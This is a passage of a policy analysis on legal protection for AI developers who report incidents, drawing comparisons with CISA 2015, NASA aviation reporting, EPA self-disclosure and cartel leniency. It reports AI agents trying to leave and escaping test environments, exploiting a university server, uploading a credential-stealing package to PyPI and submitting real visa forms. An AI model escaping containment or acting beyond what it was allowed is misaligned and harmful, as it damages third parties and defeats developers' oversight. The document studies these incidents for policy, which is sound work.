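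Intent is harder to judge, because the best evidence of what the developer knew may be in the protected report. A judge could read the report privately and decide whether to lift the protection. The law could also let a plaintiff use the report to challenge a false statement in court. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, on repairs after an accident, has a similar exception that lets a plaintiff mention the repair if the company claims none was feasible.

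A developer might also report a problem and then fail to fix it. In the delivery company's case, the developer knew in March that an agent had tried to leave the test environment, and another escaped in May. A law could protect the March report for a fixed period, say 60 days, and extend the protection only if the developer had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem. But it is hard to decide whether two failures are the same, since the May agent may have used a different route. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of recurring failures as an unresolved problem.

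Each condition makes the protection less certain. In the earlier example, silence costs the company $26 million, and reporting costs $20 million if protection cuts the chance of liability from 80% to 10%. If the company thinks it has a 30% chance of losing that protection, its chance of liability rises to 31% and reporting costs $41 million. It reports only if it thinks the chance of losing protection is below about 9%. A legislature that wants strict conditions therefore has to define them precisely or impose a larger penalty for silence.

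### What victims and the public learn

A confidential report does not help a victim who does not know that an AI agent caused the harm. The law could require the developer to send the victim a separate notice stating what the agent did, when, and which systems or data it reached. The victim needs these facts to restore its records and decide whether to sue. The developer's analysis of why its safeguards failed could stay in the protected report.

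The notice would probably not mention the near miss in March, which did not involve the delivery company. The company's lawyers could still ask in discovery for records of every earlier attempt to leave the test environment, but the developer must have kept those records. Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems might have an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would capture technical data automatically. This data would exist even if the developer filed no report, so a plaintiff could use it without relying on one. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that investigators may be unable to trace what happened from the memory systems of current AI agents, and that detailed logs can expose users' private information.

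The public could receive less detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests varying a report's detail depending on whether it is for publication, for reproducing the failure or for a court case. Standard reports would replace narrative with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide the people and companies involved. This works less well when there are only about five leading developers, because readers could probably guess which one had reported that its agent broke into a large platform that hosts AI models.

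Publishing some data still has value. Researchers have searched the FDA's public database for unnoticed drug interactions. But Gailmard and colleagues caution that incident counts mean little without usage figures. A developer with 50 incidents and 100 million users has a lower rate than one with ten incidents and a million users.

### Evidence that investigators find because of a report

The hardest problem is that a regulator can use a report to find other evidence against the developer. Suppose the developer reports, in its account of the May escape, that an engineer had left a network port open and that the test server's logs show the agent finding it. The regulator then demands the logs. They existed before the report, and the regulator never has to show the report to a court. But without the report, the regulator might not have known which of the developer's thousands of servers to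 ask about.

A law could prohibit only the use of the report itself, or it could also prohibit the use of anything investigators found because of it. The choice matters for some evidence but not for all of it:

| Evidence against the developer | If the law excludes only the report | If it also excludes evidence derived from the report |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Excluded | Excluded |
| Test logs that a regulator demanded after reading the report | Allowed | Excluded, unless the regulator would have found them anyway |
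| Testimony from an engineer whom the report led the regulator to question | Allowed | Excluded, unless the regulator would have found the engineer anyway |
| The delivery company's own server logs | Allowed | Allowed |
| Test logs that the delivery company obtained in discovery without seeing the report | Allowed | Allowed |

American criminal law shows how the stricter rule works. When the government compels a person to testify about their own crimes, it must promise not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against them. Under the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Kastigar v. United States*, prosecutors who later charge that person must prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony.

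Keeping protected testimony from influencing a later prosecution can be very difficult. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, under a promise that his testimony would not be used against him. Prosecutors sealed the evidence they had already gathered and tried to avoid learning what he said. An appeals court still set aside his convictions, because trial witnesses had followed the televised testimony and it might have influenced them. The prosecution eventually dropped the case. A regulator that closely supervises five AI developers would face a similar problem if its staff had read every report.

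Congress does not have to go that far for AI developers, because companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. It could instead protect a record based on why it was created. Federal law already keeps out of court certain information that local governments compile for road safety programmes. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers material compiled for the programme but not records that another agency collected for its own purposes, such as accident reports held by the sheriff. A similar rule would protect the analysis a developer writes for the government. It would not protect existing records such as ordinary test logs, even if the developer attached them to its report or the report led a regulator to them.

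That rule is fairer to victims but gives the developer less reason to report. In the earlier example, suppose a regulator's ability to follow leads raises the chance of liability after a report from 10% to 50%. Reporting then costs $60 million, compared with $26 million for silence. The concealment penalty would have to exceed $190 million to make the developer report, compared with $340 million without any protection. Protecting only the report therefore still helps, but the law would have to rely heavily on penalties and detection.

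Good administration could reduce the conflict. The agency that receives reports could keep them from enforcement staff and record everyone who opens them. If a developer later claimed that a regulator had followed a lead from its report, a judge could check the access record. Regulators could also demand a standard set of logs from every developer on a fixed schedule, which would give them a reason to hold the evidence that did not depend on a report. The word "solely" in CIRCIA's limit on regulators leaves room for dispute, because a regulator that reads a report and then obtains the same facts from a server could argue that the report is no longer its only source.

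Private plaintiffs pose less of a problem because they normally would not see a confidential report. A law could therefore stop regulators from using evidence derived from a near-miss report but let them follow leads from a report of serious harm. Wei and Heim find that researchers generally agree companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. If the near miss later became relevant to a victim's claim, as in the delivery company's case, the victim could still seek the original logs in discovery.

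### Why both sides object

Supporters of broader legal protection think the compromise leaves developers with too much risk. A developer would have to report a serious incident, notify the victim and keep the logs that the victim needs to sue. The victim could not use the report in court but might win without it. The victim could also publish the notice, which could damage the developer's reputation. The developer may therefore think the government offers it very little in return for these duties.

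Supporters of full liability think the developer gets too much protection. The near-miss report might contain the clearest statement that the developer knew of the danger, and the delivery company would have to prove that knowledge from logs and testimony instead. A large company could afford to do this, but a small one with a $3 million loss might settle for a small sum or give up. The developer might also delay a case by arguing over whether each document came from the report.

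The disagreement is narrower than these objections suggest, since the investigative powers that Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants do not depend on using the reports in court. Companies could accept such powers more easily if the conditions for protection were clear. The two sides would still disagree about whether investigators should be allowed to follow leads from the reports. Investigators would lose much of the benefit of a report if they could not, but developers may prefer to write very little if a report can start an investigation.

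## Whether legal protection has produced more disclosure

The proposals for protecting AI companies assume that a company will report more if its report cannot hurt it. CISA 2015 has protected sharing for most of the past eleven years, and the government has counted what passes through its main sharing system. Those counts are weak evidence of the law's effect because a handful of participants dominate them. Better evidence comes from aviation, pollution and price-fixing, where researchers have compared what people reported under different rules and levels of enforcement.

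### The government's automated sharing programme

Since 2016, the cybersecurity agency has run Automated Indicator Sharing, the server-to-server exchange that CISA 2015 called for. In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participation had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators fell by 93% over the same period, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

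The inspector general gave two main reasons. A key federal agency had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information out of its own system. The cybersecurity agency also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. It stopped promoting the programme in May 2022 and gave no explanation. One major organisation found out about the programme only through its own research.

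Congress did not change the legal protection between 2020 and 2022, so the protection cannot explain the fall, but it did not prevent the fall either. The inspector general's account of why participants left is incomplete. Yearly figures in DHS OIG's next review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), show that the number of participants halved in 2021, before the agency stopped its outreach.

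| Year | Participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

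The volume depends very little on the number of participants. It fell by about 9 million in 2022, about as many as the federal agency that left had been supplying. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private company, a security platform that joined in March and passes on indicators from its own customers. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The company supplied 89% of one collection and 83% of another. It added more than 4 million items to each, so the total may count many indicators twice.

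Another reason these numbers are a poor measure of disclosure is that an indicator can be as small as a single internet address, and one attack can produce thousands of indicators. A company that sends 10,000 addresses used by criminals helps other defenders but may reveal nothing about its own mistakes. The programme's figures also leave out most of what companies tell each other through industry centres or tell the FBI directly.

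The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes a more favourable view. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that policies and actions under CISA 2015 "have positively contributed" to sharing. GAO says that the Act led to automated tools, and that companies and other outside organisations previously had no readily available way to share threat information. The second claim seems too strong for sharing in general, because industry centres had existed since the late 1990s, but it is fair for automated exchange with the government. GAO relied on its own earlier reviews and those of inspectors general, which mostly check whether agencies followed the Act. It did not estimate how much companies would have shared without legal protection.

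Some companies remain afraid to share information even with the Act in force. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence agencies' inspector general compiled from reviews at seven departments and offices, lists barriers to sharing in 2023 and 2024. The Justice Department reported that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust problems, and that some thought cooperating with law enforcement could bring trouble with regulators. The Act has an antitrust exemption, so the companies worried about antitrust either did not know about it or had lawyers who did not trust it. The fear about regulators has more basis in the Act's wording.

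### What happened when the protection lapsed

CISA 2015 expired for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days in early 2026. If legal protection were the main reason companies shared, sharing should have dropped sharply.

Many people in Washington expected companies to share less threat information if CISA 2015 expired. In CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*, Emily Park, a Democratic aide on the Senate homeland security committee, suggested that sharing might fall by 80–90%. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, expected most sharing by private companies to stop because lawyers, rather than security staff, would decide whether to share. CyberScoop noted that some of the organisations warning of a decline benefited from the law, and that other observers doubted the effect would be so drastic.

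Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance made a milder forecast when the Act expired, telling Cybersecurity Dive that some collaboration would continue, "but likely at reduced levels and requiring more human oversight". He thought companies would probably keep sharing with each other because they did not expect antitrust investigations soon.

Sharing did not collapse during the lapse. About a month in, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said it was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Andersen wanted Congress to renew the law for ten years, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage, although he might have wanted to reassure people that the agency was still working. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also reports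 that the practical effect seemed limited. In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing.

Daniel's remark is weaker evidence than it appears. He was describing the whole year in which the Act had no long-term renewal, and the Act was in force for most of that year. He also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His members belong to an alliance that exists to exchange threat intelligence, so they would probably be among the last companies to stop sharing.

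By contrast, Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote in CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025) that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. He attributed the figure to preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners but did not name them or explain how they had counted. He also wrote that several industry centres were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late.

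Centrella and Andersen could both be right. If the company that dominated the government's automated programme in 2024 paused its feed in October 2025, the volume would have collapsed even if every other company kept sharing as before. The inspector general's published figures stop at the end of 2024, so they cannot show whether this happened.

The lapse seems to have had a clearer effect on speed. In *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), Carrie Cordero and Morgan Peirce of the Center for a New American Security, a research group, report that uncertainty slowed sharing but did not end it. An official at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that companies involved lawyers more often before sharing anything. Health-ISAC's chief security officer noticed that companies were less willing to tell the federal government about threats. Delay matters because attackers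 can change internet addresses within days. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told a conference covered by Inside Cybersecurity that legal reviews before 2015 often took so long that the information was no longer relevant when it reached the government.

But the lapse was a poor test of legal protection, because every American company lost it on the same day, leaving no comparable group that kept it. The government also shut down that day, which sent many federal employees home. According to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, the cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff during the first year of President Trump's second term. Daniel blames a drop in government alerts on staffing and money, not on the lapse. FDD (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the government was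 also replacing CIPAC, an arrangement that protected joint discussions between companies and federal officials, and had not confirmed that the replacement would offer the same protection.

These problems would tend to make the lapse look more harmful than it was, but others would hide its effect. Companies expected Congress to restore the law, and some acted as if it already had. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon told MeriTalk that Halcyon would keep sharing as though the protections still applied, because it expected a renewal. That was reasonable, since the February 2026 renewal was probably retroactive. Companies had also spent ten years building connections and signing agreements, and would not have abandoned them over a six-week gap. Repealing the protection permanently, or never offering it in the first place, could have a much larger effect.

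The lapse shows at most that companies already used to sharing attackers' methods mostly continued for a few weeks without guaranteed legal protection. It does not show whether they would have admitted their own failures, and CISA 2015 had never done much to encourage such admissions.

### Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

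The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 so that pilots everywhere would hear about such near misses. It soon realised that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it has done so through the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

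Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers can send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call the person to ask questions. They then remove the person's name from the report and return the identifying part of the form as proof of reporting, without keeping a copy. The FAA is not allowed to use the report in an enforcement case.

The reporter also gets some protection for the conduct. Suppose a pilot climbs to 12,000 feet when cleared only to 11,000, reports the mistake to NASA, and the FAA later discovers it from radar records. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and that finding stays on record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets certain conditions:

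- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned of it or should have.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, recently around 100,000 a year. A protected system can therefore collect reports on a large scale for decades. The totals do not measure how many of those reports the protection produced, because air traffic has also grown, online forms have made reporting easier, and many airlines now forward reports from their own safety programmes.

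Better evidence of why people report comes from the 1980s, when the FAA installed software at air traffic control centres that automatically detected when aircraft flew too close together. Michal Tamuz found in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) that reports to NASA increased afterwards. The legal protection had not changed, but pilots' mistakes were now more likely to be detected, so pilots had more to gain from a waiver. In the earlier formula, q had risen while r stayed low.

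Some of those extra reports may have described events that the computers had already found, so the increase in reports may overstate the increase in knowledge. Even the duplicates could be useful, because a computer can record that two aircraft came too close but not that a pilot misheard an instruction.

The NASA system protects individuals, so it provides limited evidence about companies. A pilot involved in a near miss risks losing a licence but faces little risk of a lawsuit. An airline or an AI developer may face claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which the NASA system does not prevent. The system's most serious exclusion, accidents, would also matter more for AI, because accidents are what victims of AI incidents would want a developer to report.

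### Companies that report their own pollution

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and fix their own violations. Its current Audit Policy generally gives companies 21 days to disclose a violation and 60 days to correct it. The EPA can then waive the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

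Suppose a factory saves $200,000 by delaying the purchase of a filter and would normally owe that amount plus $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it qualifies for the full reduction, it pays only the $200,000, so it doesn't profit from the delay. Neighbours injured by the pollution can still sue.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared disclosures under this policy with facilities' inspection and enforcement records. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken certain enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to disclose if their state gave them immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Both protection and scrutiny therefore seem to encourage disclosure, as the earlier cost comparison suggested.

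The study's main weakness is that regulators do not inspect factories at random. They may inspect those with the most violations, which also have more to disclose. Short and Toffel could adjust for a factory's known history but not for undiscovered violations. Still, the combination of results is hard to explain if companies disclose only to be good citizens.

In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Sarah Stafford found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations. Facilities that disclosed could then expect fewer inspections, and the benefit was larger for those with poor records. Stafford points out that a company could exploit this by reporting a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a more serious one.

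Two other studies suggest that companies do report mainly minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed cases were typically less serious and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. A regulator may therefore learn little about the most dangerous factories from an increase in disclosures.

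The second study concerns a Michigan law that keeps companies' environmental audits confidential and gives immunity from some penalties for violations that companies find and disclose. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) examined manufacturing facilities in the state. Even with these protections, facilities with poor records were less likely to audit themselves, and the audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

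### Cartel members who confess

When companies secretly agree to fix prices, each of them can prove the crime. Since 1978 the US Justice Department has offered leniency to a company that confesses. At first, prosecutors had wide discretion over whether to grant it, and only about one company a year applied.

In August 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first qualifying company to come forward before an investigation had begun. It also protected that company's cooperating executives from prosecution and allowed some companies to qualify after an investigation had started. Applications rose to more than one a month. Penalties for cartels had also increased in the preceding years, so the 1993 changes were probably not the only cause.

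Leniency works by making cartel members distrust each other. Suppose confessing costs a company $30 million in damages to customers, while being caught costs it the same damages plus a $100 million fine. If investigators have a 20% chance of uncovering the cartel without help, silence has an expected cost of $26 million, so the company keeps quiet. If the company also thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner will confess first, the chance of exposure rises to 28% and the expected cost of silence rises to $36.4 million, so it does better by confessing. These figures are invented, but they show how a small suspicion can change the decision when only the first company to confess is protected.

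Nathan Miller (2009) tested the policy in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using 20 years of American cartel prosecutions on both sides of the 1993 change. A rise in detected cartels would not by itself show that the policy worked, because companies might have been forming more of them, so Miller looked at the timing. Discoveries rose just after the new policy began and later fell below their level before the change, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

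Miller used a mathematical model of how cartels form and break up to estimate that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation rate by 59%. The second figure is especially useful because it concerns harm and not just reports. But nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so both estimates depend on the model. Discoveries could also have fallen because the surviving cartels learned to hide better.

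This policy protects companies from criminal punishment for the conduct, but customers can still sue. Since 2004, a company that receives leniency and cooperates with the plaintiffs has had to pay only the actual damages it caused, instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally allows. Congress made this change because the threat of triple damages in private lawsuits was discouraging companies from confessing, even with a promise of no prosecution.

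### What the successful programmes have in common

The table compares the conditions under which people and companies decide whether to report.

| Programme | Risk of staying silent | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains | How clear the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Very little, since sharing is voluntary | An agency that passes it to other departments | Warnings from others, which it can receive without contributing | Clear on lawsuits over sharing, less clear on regulators |
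| Aviation reports to NASA | A fine or loss of a licence if the FAA finds out | An agency that cannot punish | No penalty for many honest mistakes, and safety warnings | Clear deadline and exclusions |
| EPA Audit Policy | Inspections and larger fines | The regulator | A smaller fine and often fewer inspections | Published conditions, which the EPA applies |
| Cartel leniency | Prosecution, especially if another member confesses first | The prosecutor | No criminal charges | Automatic for the first company that qualifies before an investigation |

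Legal protection seems to work best on those who already have reason to worry about being found out. In the other three programmes, unlike in cyber sharing, anyone who stays silent faces a credible risk of exposure. Pilots reported more when computers were monitoring them, factories disclosed more after enforcement, and cartel members had reason to fear each other. None of these studies isolates the effect of that risk perfectly, but their findings are consistent across different industries.

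The programmes differ more in who receives the report. NASA's independence mattered to pilots, yet companies confess to prosecutors and the EPA, which can both punish them. A recipient can apparently earn trust either by having no power to punish or by reliably giving up that power under stated conditions. The 1993 change to cartel leniency is an example of the second, because the department remained the prosecutor but left itself much less discretion to refuse leniency.

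Clear rules also make it easier for lawyers to advise a company. They can tell it whether it is within 21 days of discovering a pollution violation, but cannot easily predict whether an official will consider the company cooperative. The White House task force's November advice on leniency after cyberattacks leaves each agency to decide, which makes it closer to the 1978 cartel policy than to the 1993 one.

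Useful feedback matters most when the reporter has little to fear. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, and alerts organisations that can fix a hazard, so a pilot who reports a confusing runway sign may see the airport replace it. Feedback from cyber sharing has often been less useful. According to IC OIG, one Treasury office received information from the cybersecurity agency weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Energy Department officials described fatigue among industry partners who received too many indicators. DHS OIG sent questions to 135 participants, and the ten companies that answered found the automated programme useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

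An AI developer that hides an incident inside its own network is currently unlikely to be found out, much like a pilot who stayed silent before the computers were introduced. Evidence from other industries suggests that legal protection for reports would do little to increase disclosure of serious failures unless lawmakers also made discovery more likely.

### More reports, better reports and less harm

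A programme can collect many reports that are of little use. DHS OIG (2022) reported that in 2019 and 2020 the cybersecurity agency increased the number of non-federal participants in its automated programme by 13%, but made only limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Quality is also a problem in the later figures. Commerce Department officials said that many of the indicators they received lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant. A company that receives an internet address without a date or a description of the attack may block a harmless website that now uses the same address.

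The agency has since added a score that lets participants filter indicators by the agency's opinion of them, but a score doesn't replace an explanation that the contributor left out. CISA 2015 may contribute to these omissions, since it protects the technical description of an attack more clearly than an account of how a company let it happen. Reports to NASA often explain more because a person describes the mistake in their own words and an analyst can call them back. The reports still don't show how common a mistake is. NASA warns users of its database that people choose whether to report, so a rise in reports of one hazard may only mean that more pilots have heard about it.

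Evidence on harm is scarcer still. Centrella reported a 12% rise in ransomware activity detected on healthcare networks after CISA 2015 lapsed, and attributed part of it to slower sharing. But a few weeks of data are not enough to separate the effect of the lapse from ordinary changes in criminal activity, and Centrella gave no figure for comparable networks elsewhere. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the attackers and warned 80 other countries. The case shows that shared information can be useful, although companies facing such a serious attack might have cooperated without the law.

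The Act requires inspectors general to count how often agencies use shared information to prosecute certain crimes, but the Justice Department told them it does not keep such a count because evidence usually comes from several sources. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities that disclosed environmental violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is more encouraging than the Michigan result, but the studies examined different programmes and measured success differently. Also, companies that volunteer for a federal programme may already intend to improve.

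*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, helps explain when companies keep such promises. Short and Toffel followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. A threat can therefore lead a company to report a problem without fixing it, so someone has to inspect the facility afterward.

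## Whether an AI developer is in the position of a hacked company

A bank or hospital that shares a warning under CISA 2015 is usually the victim of someone else's crime. In a control incident, the AI developer's own system does the damage. Supporters of legal protection think this difference matters little, because other companies need the warning either way. Opponents think the cybersecurity laws are a poor model because those laws were a bargain with victims, and the developer is not a victim.

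Some members of Congress took the opponents' view after Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three companies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked about "any potential negligence on the part of Anthropic" and called for an investigation of the company's culpability. But a hacked company can be negligent too. The online pharmacy let a criminal in by leaving a server without updates for five months. The difference is that a careless AI developer lets its own product out.

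Official guidance was slow to cover incidents that an AI system itself causes. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a presentation from May 2026, lists the roles AI can play in an incident. An attack on an AI system fits the working definition of a cyber incident that NIST shares with the cybersecurity agency, but the use of an AI system to deceive people does not. The presentation also lists AI as a tool that makes an attacker or defender more effective, but it doesn't list an agent that attacks without anyone telling it to. National Law Review explains that the agencies' guidance of October 2026 added this category as the "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the problem rather than its target.

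CISA 2015 lets any company share a cyber threat indicator, regardless of who created the threat, so an AI developer could share information about an attack by its own agent. But the Act leaves the developer with different legal risks from a hacked company. A hacked company can still face claims from customers who say its defences were weak, while the developer can still face claims from the company its agent attacked, and possibly prosecution.

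### Three positions a developer can be in

An AI developer most resembles a hacked company when someone attacks it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. The respondents ranked deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance, and better sharing of threats and incidents second. The paper argues that a small number of private developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone. If spies copied a model's weights, the developer could share how they got in and what they took, as a hacked bank could, and the usual argument for legally protecting such a report applies in full. The thieves could also remove the model's safeguards and use it to harm other people, so the government has more reason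 to want the report quickly than after most thefts of customer data.

A developer may also find a flaw in someone else's software. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems within hours, in a test the company ran with intelligence agencies. A developer that reports such a flaw, like one that reports to Gold Eagle, admits no failure of its own, so it mainly needs permission to test and a safe way to tell the system's owner.

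A finder who has no permission to test a system can become the source of the harm. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which a Claude model ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used that flaw to run commands there. Anthropic could not explain how it knew about the flaw without revealing that its model had exploited it.

The argument for protection is hardest to make when an agent harms a third party. In one of the July cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, on the mistaken assumption that this was part of a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them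 for malware. The model's code stole credentials from the company and used them to reach more of its systems.

The security company is in the position of the hacked company, and CISA 2015 would protect it if it warned others about the package. But only the developer's records could show why a model had written the package and how it had reached the internet. Other developers need that explanation to fix their own tests. The reason to protect the developer's disclosure is to prevent the next incident, since fairness to the developer that caused the last one is a weak argument. If the developer were also immune from liability for its conduct, the security company would have to pay for its own repairs.

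Responsibility may also be divided. The security firm Irregular built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's attacks, and misconfigured test environments gave the models internet access they were not meant to have, according to SC Media. (Irregular's staff also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which discloses that the firm could profit from its recommendations.) A reporting law that protected only developers would give a test builder no reason to hand over its records.

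| Developer's position | What its report reveals | How well CISA 2015 fits | Case for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks it or steals its model | The attacker's methods, and perhaps weak defences | Well | The same as for other hacked companies |
| It finds a flaw in someone else's software | The owner's weakness | Well | Strong for the sharing, if the developer had permission to test |
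| Its agent harms a third party | Its own failure | Partly | Strong for the lessons, weak for the underlying liability |

### Applying the 2015 Act to the visa forms

An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The case shows how far the Act extends. Anthropic has described a model that submitted a real government form instead of a practice copy, but PJ Media notes that the company did not name the agency, so it is unclear whether this is the same event.

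Several parts of the definition of an indicator depend on whether there was a "cybersecurity threat". Under the U.S. Code, this is an action through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its data, for example by exposing the data, corrupting it or taking the system offline. Submitting a web form is an action through a computer system, and in Anthropic's incidents it was arguably unauthorised. The White House called the incidents an "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

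The requirement of an "effort to adversely impact" is harder to meet. Anthropic could argue that false applications damage the integrity of a government database. But the model was apparently trying to complete a task, and it sent the website the kind of form the site was built to receive. Twenty forms would not have slowed the site down. The threat to availability would be obvious if an agent had sent 20 million and the site had crashed.

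The definition of a threat excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that solely breach a consumer term of service. Neither exclusion settles the matter. The First Amendment probably does not protect a false visa application, and the rules for a visa application are hardly consumer terms.

The forms also have to fit an item on the statute's list:

| Part of the definition | How it applies to the visa forms | Does it fit? |
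|---|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | The model filled in forms and did not probe for weaknesses | No |
| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | Only if the model got past a check on automated users, or one of Anthropic's own controls | Uncertain |
| A security vulnerability | A gap in Anthropic's test procedure, if it helped to defeat a security control | Uncertain, but the best argument |
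| A method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in | No official gave the model access to anything | No |
| Malicious command and control | The definition includes unauthorised remote "use of" a system, but the term normally refers to controlling compromised machines | Probably not |
| Harm caused by an incident | The department found no breach and processed nothing | Probably not |
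| Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat | Depends on whether there was a threat | Probably not |

The argument about Anthropic's test procedure works because a "security control" can be managerial, operational or technical, and the statute does not specify whose control it must be. A barrier that keeps a model off the internet protects outside websites as well as the developer, so a hole in it could be a security vulnerability. But Anthropic's review also covered tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. If the visa forms came from one of those tests, no barrier failed and the model departed from its task. A lawyer could argue that the instructions given to a model are a managerial control, but relying on that argument would be risky for a company.

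Even then, the Act covers only information "necessary to describe or identify" the vulnerability. A description of the vulnerability would qualify, but the model's full reasoning, the details of its training and the emails in which staff decided when to tell the government probably would not. The government's October guidance asks companies to focus their voluntary reports on an agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, which is the material the Act protects least clearly.

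Anthropic would also need a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning the protection of a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. Helping the State Department find and remove false records or warning other developers about the gap might count. A report sent only to reassure the public would not count.

### What protection would remain

If the description of the gap qualified, Anthropic would get the Act's usual protection for sharing it, but anyone harmed by the forms could still sue over them.

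Anthropic would also have to use the right channel. The State Department is not among the seven departments and offices that the U.S. Code lists to receive indicators automatically. It also does not regulate Anthropic, so the exception for a company writing to its own regulator would not apply. An email straight to the department could forfeit the protection from lawsuits. A telephone call might preserve it, because the channel rule in the U.S. Code mentions email, web forms and automated systems but not calls.

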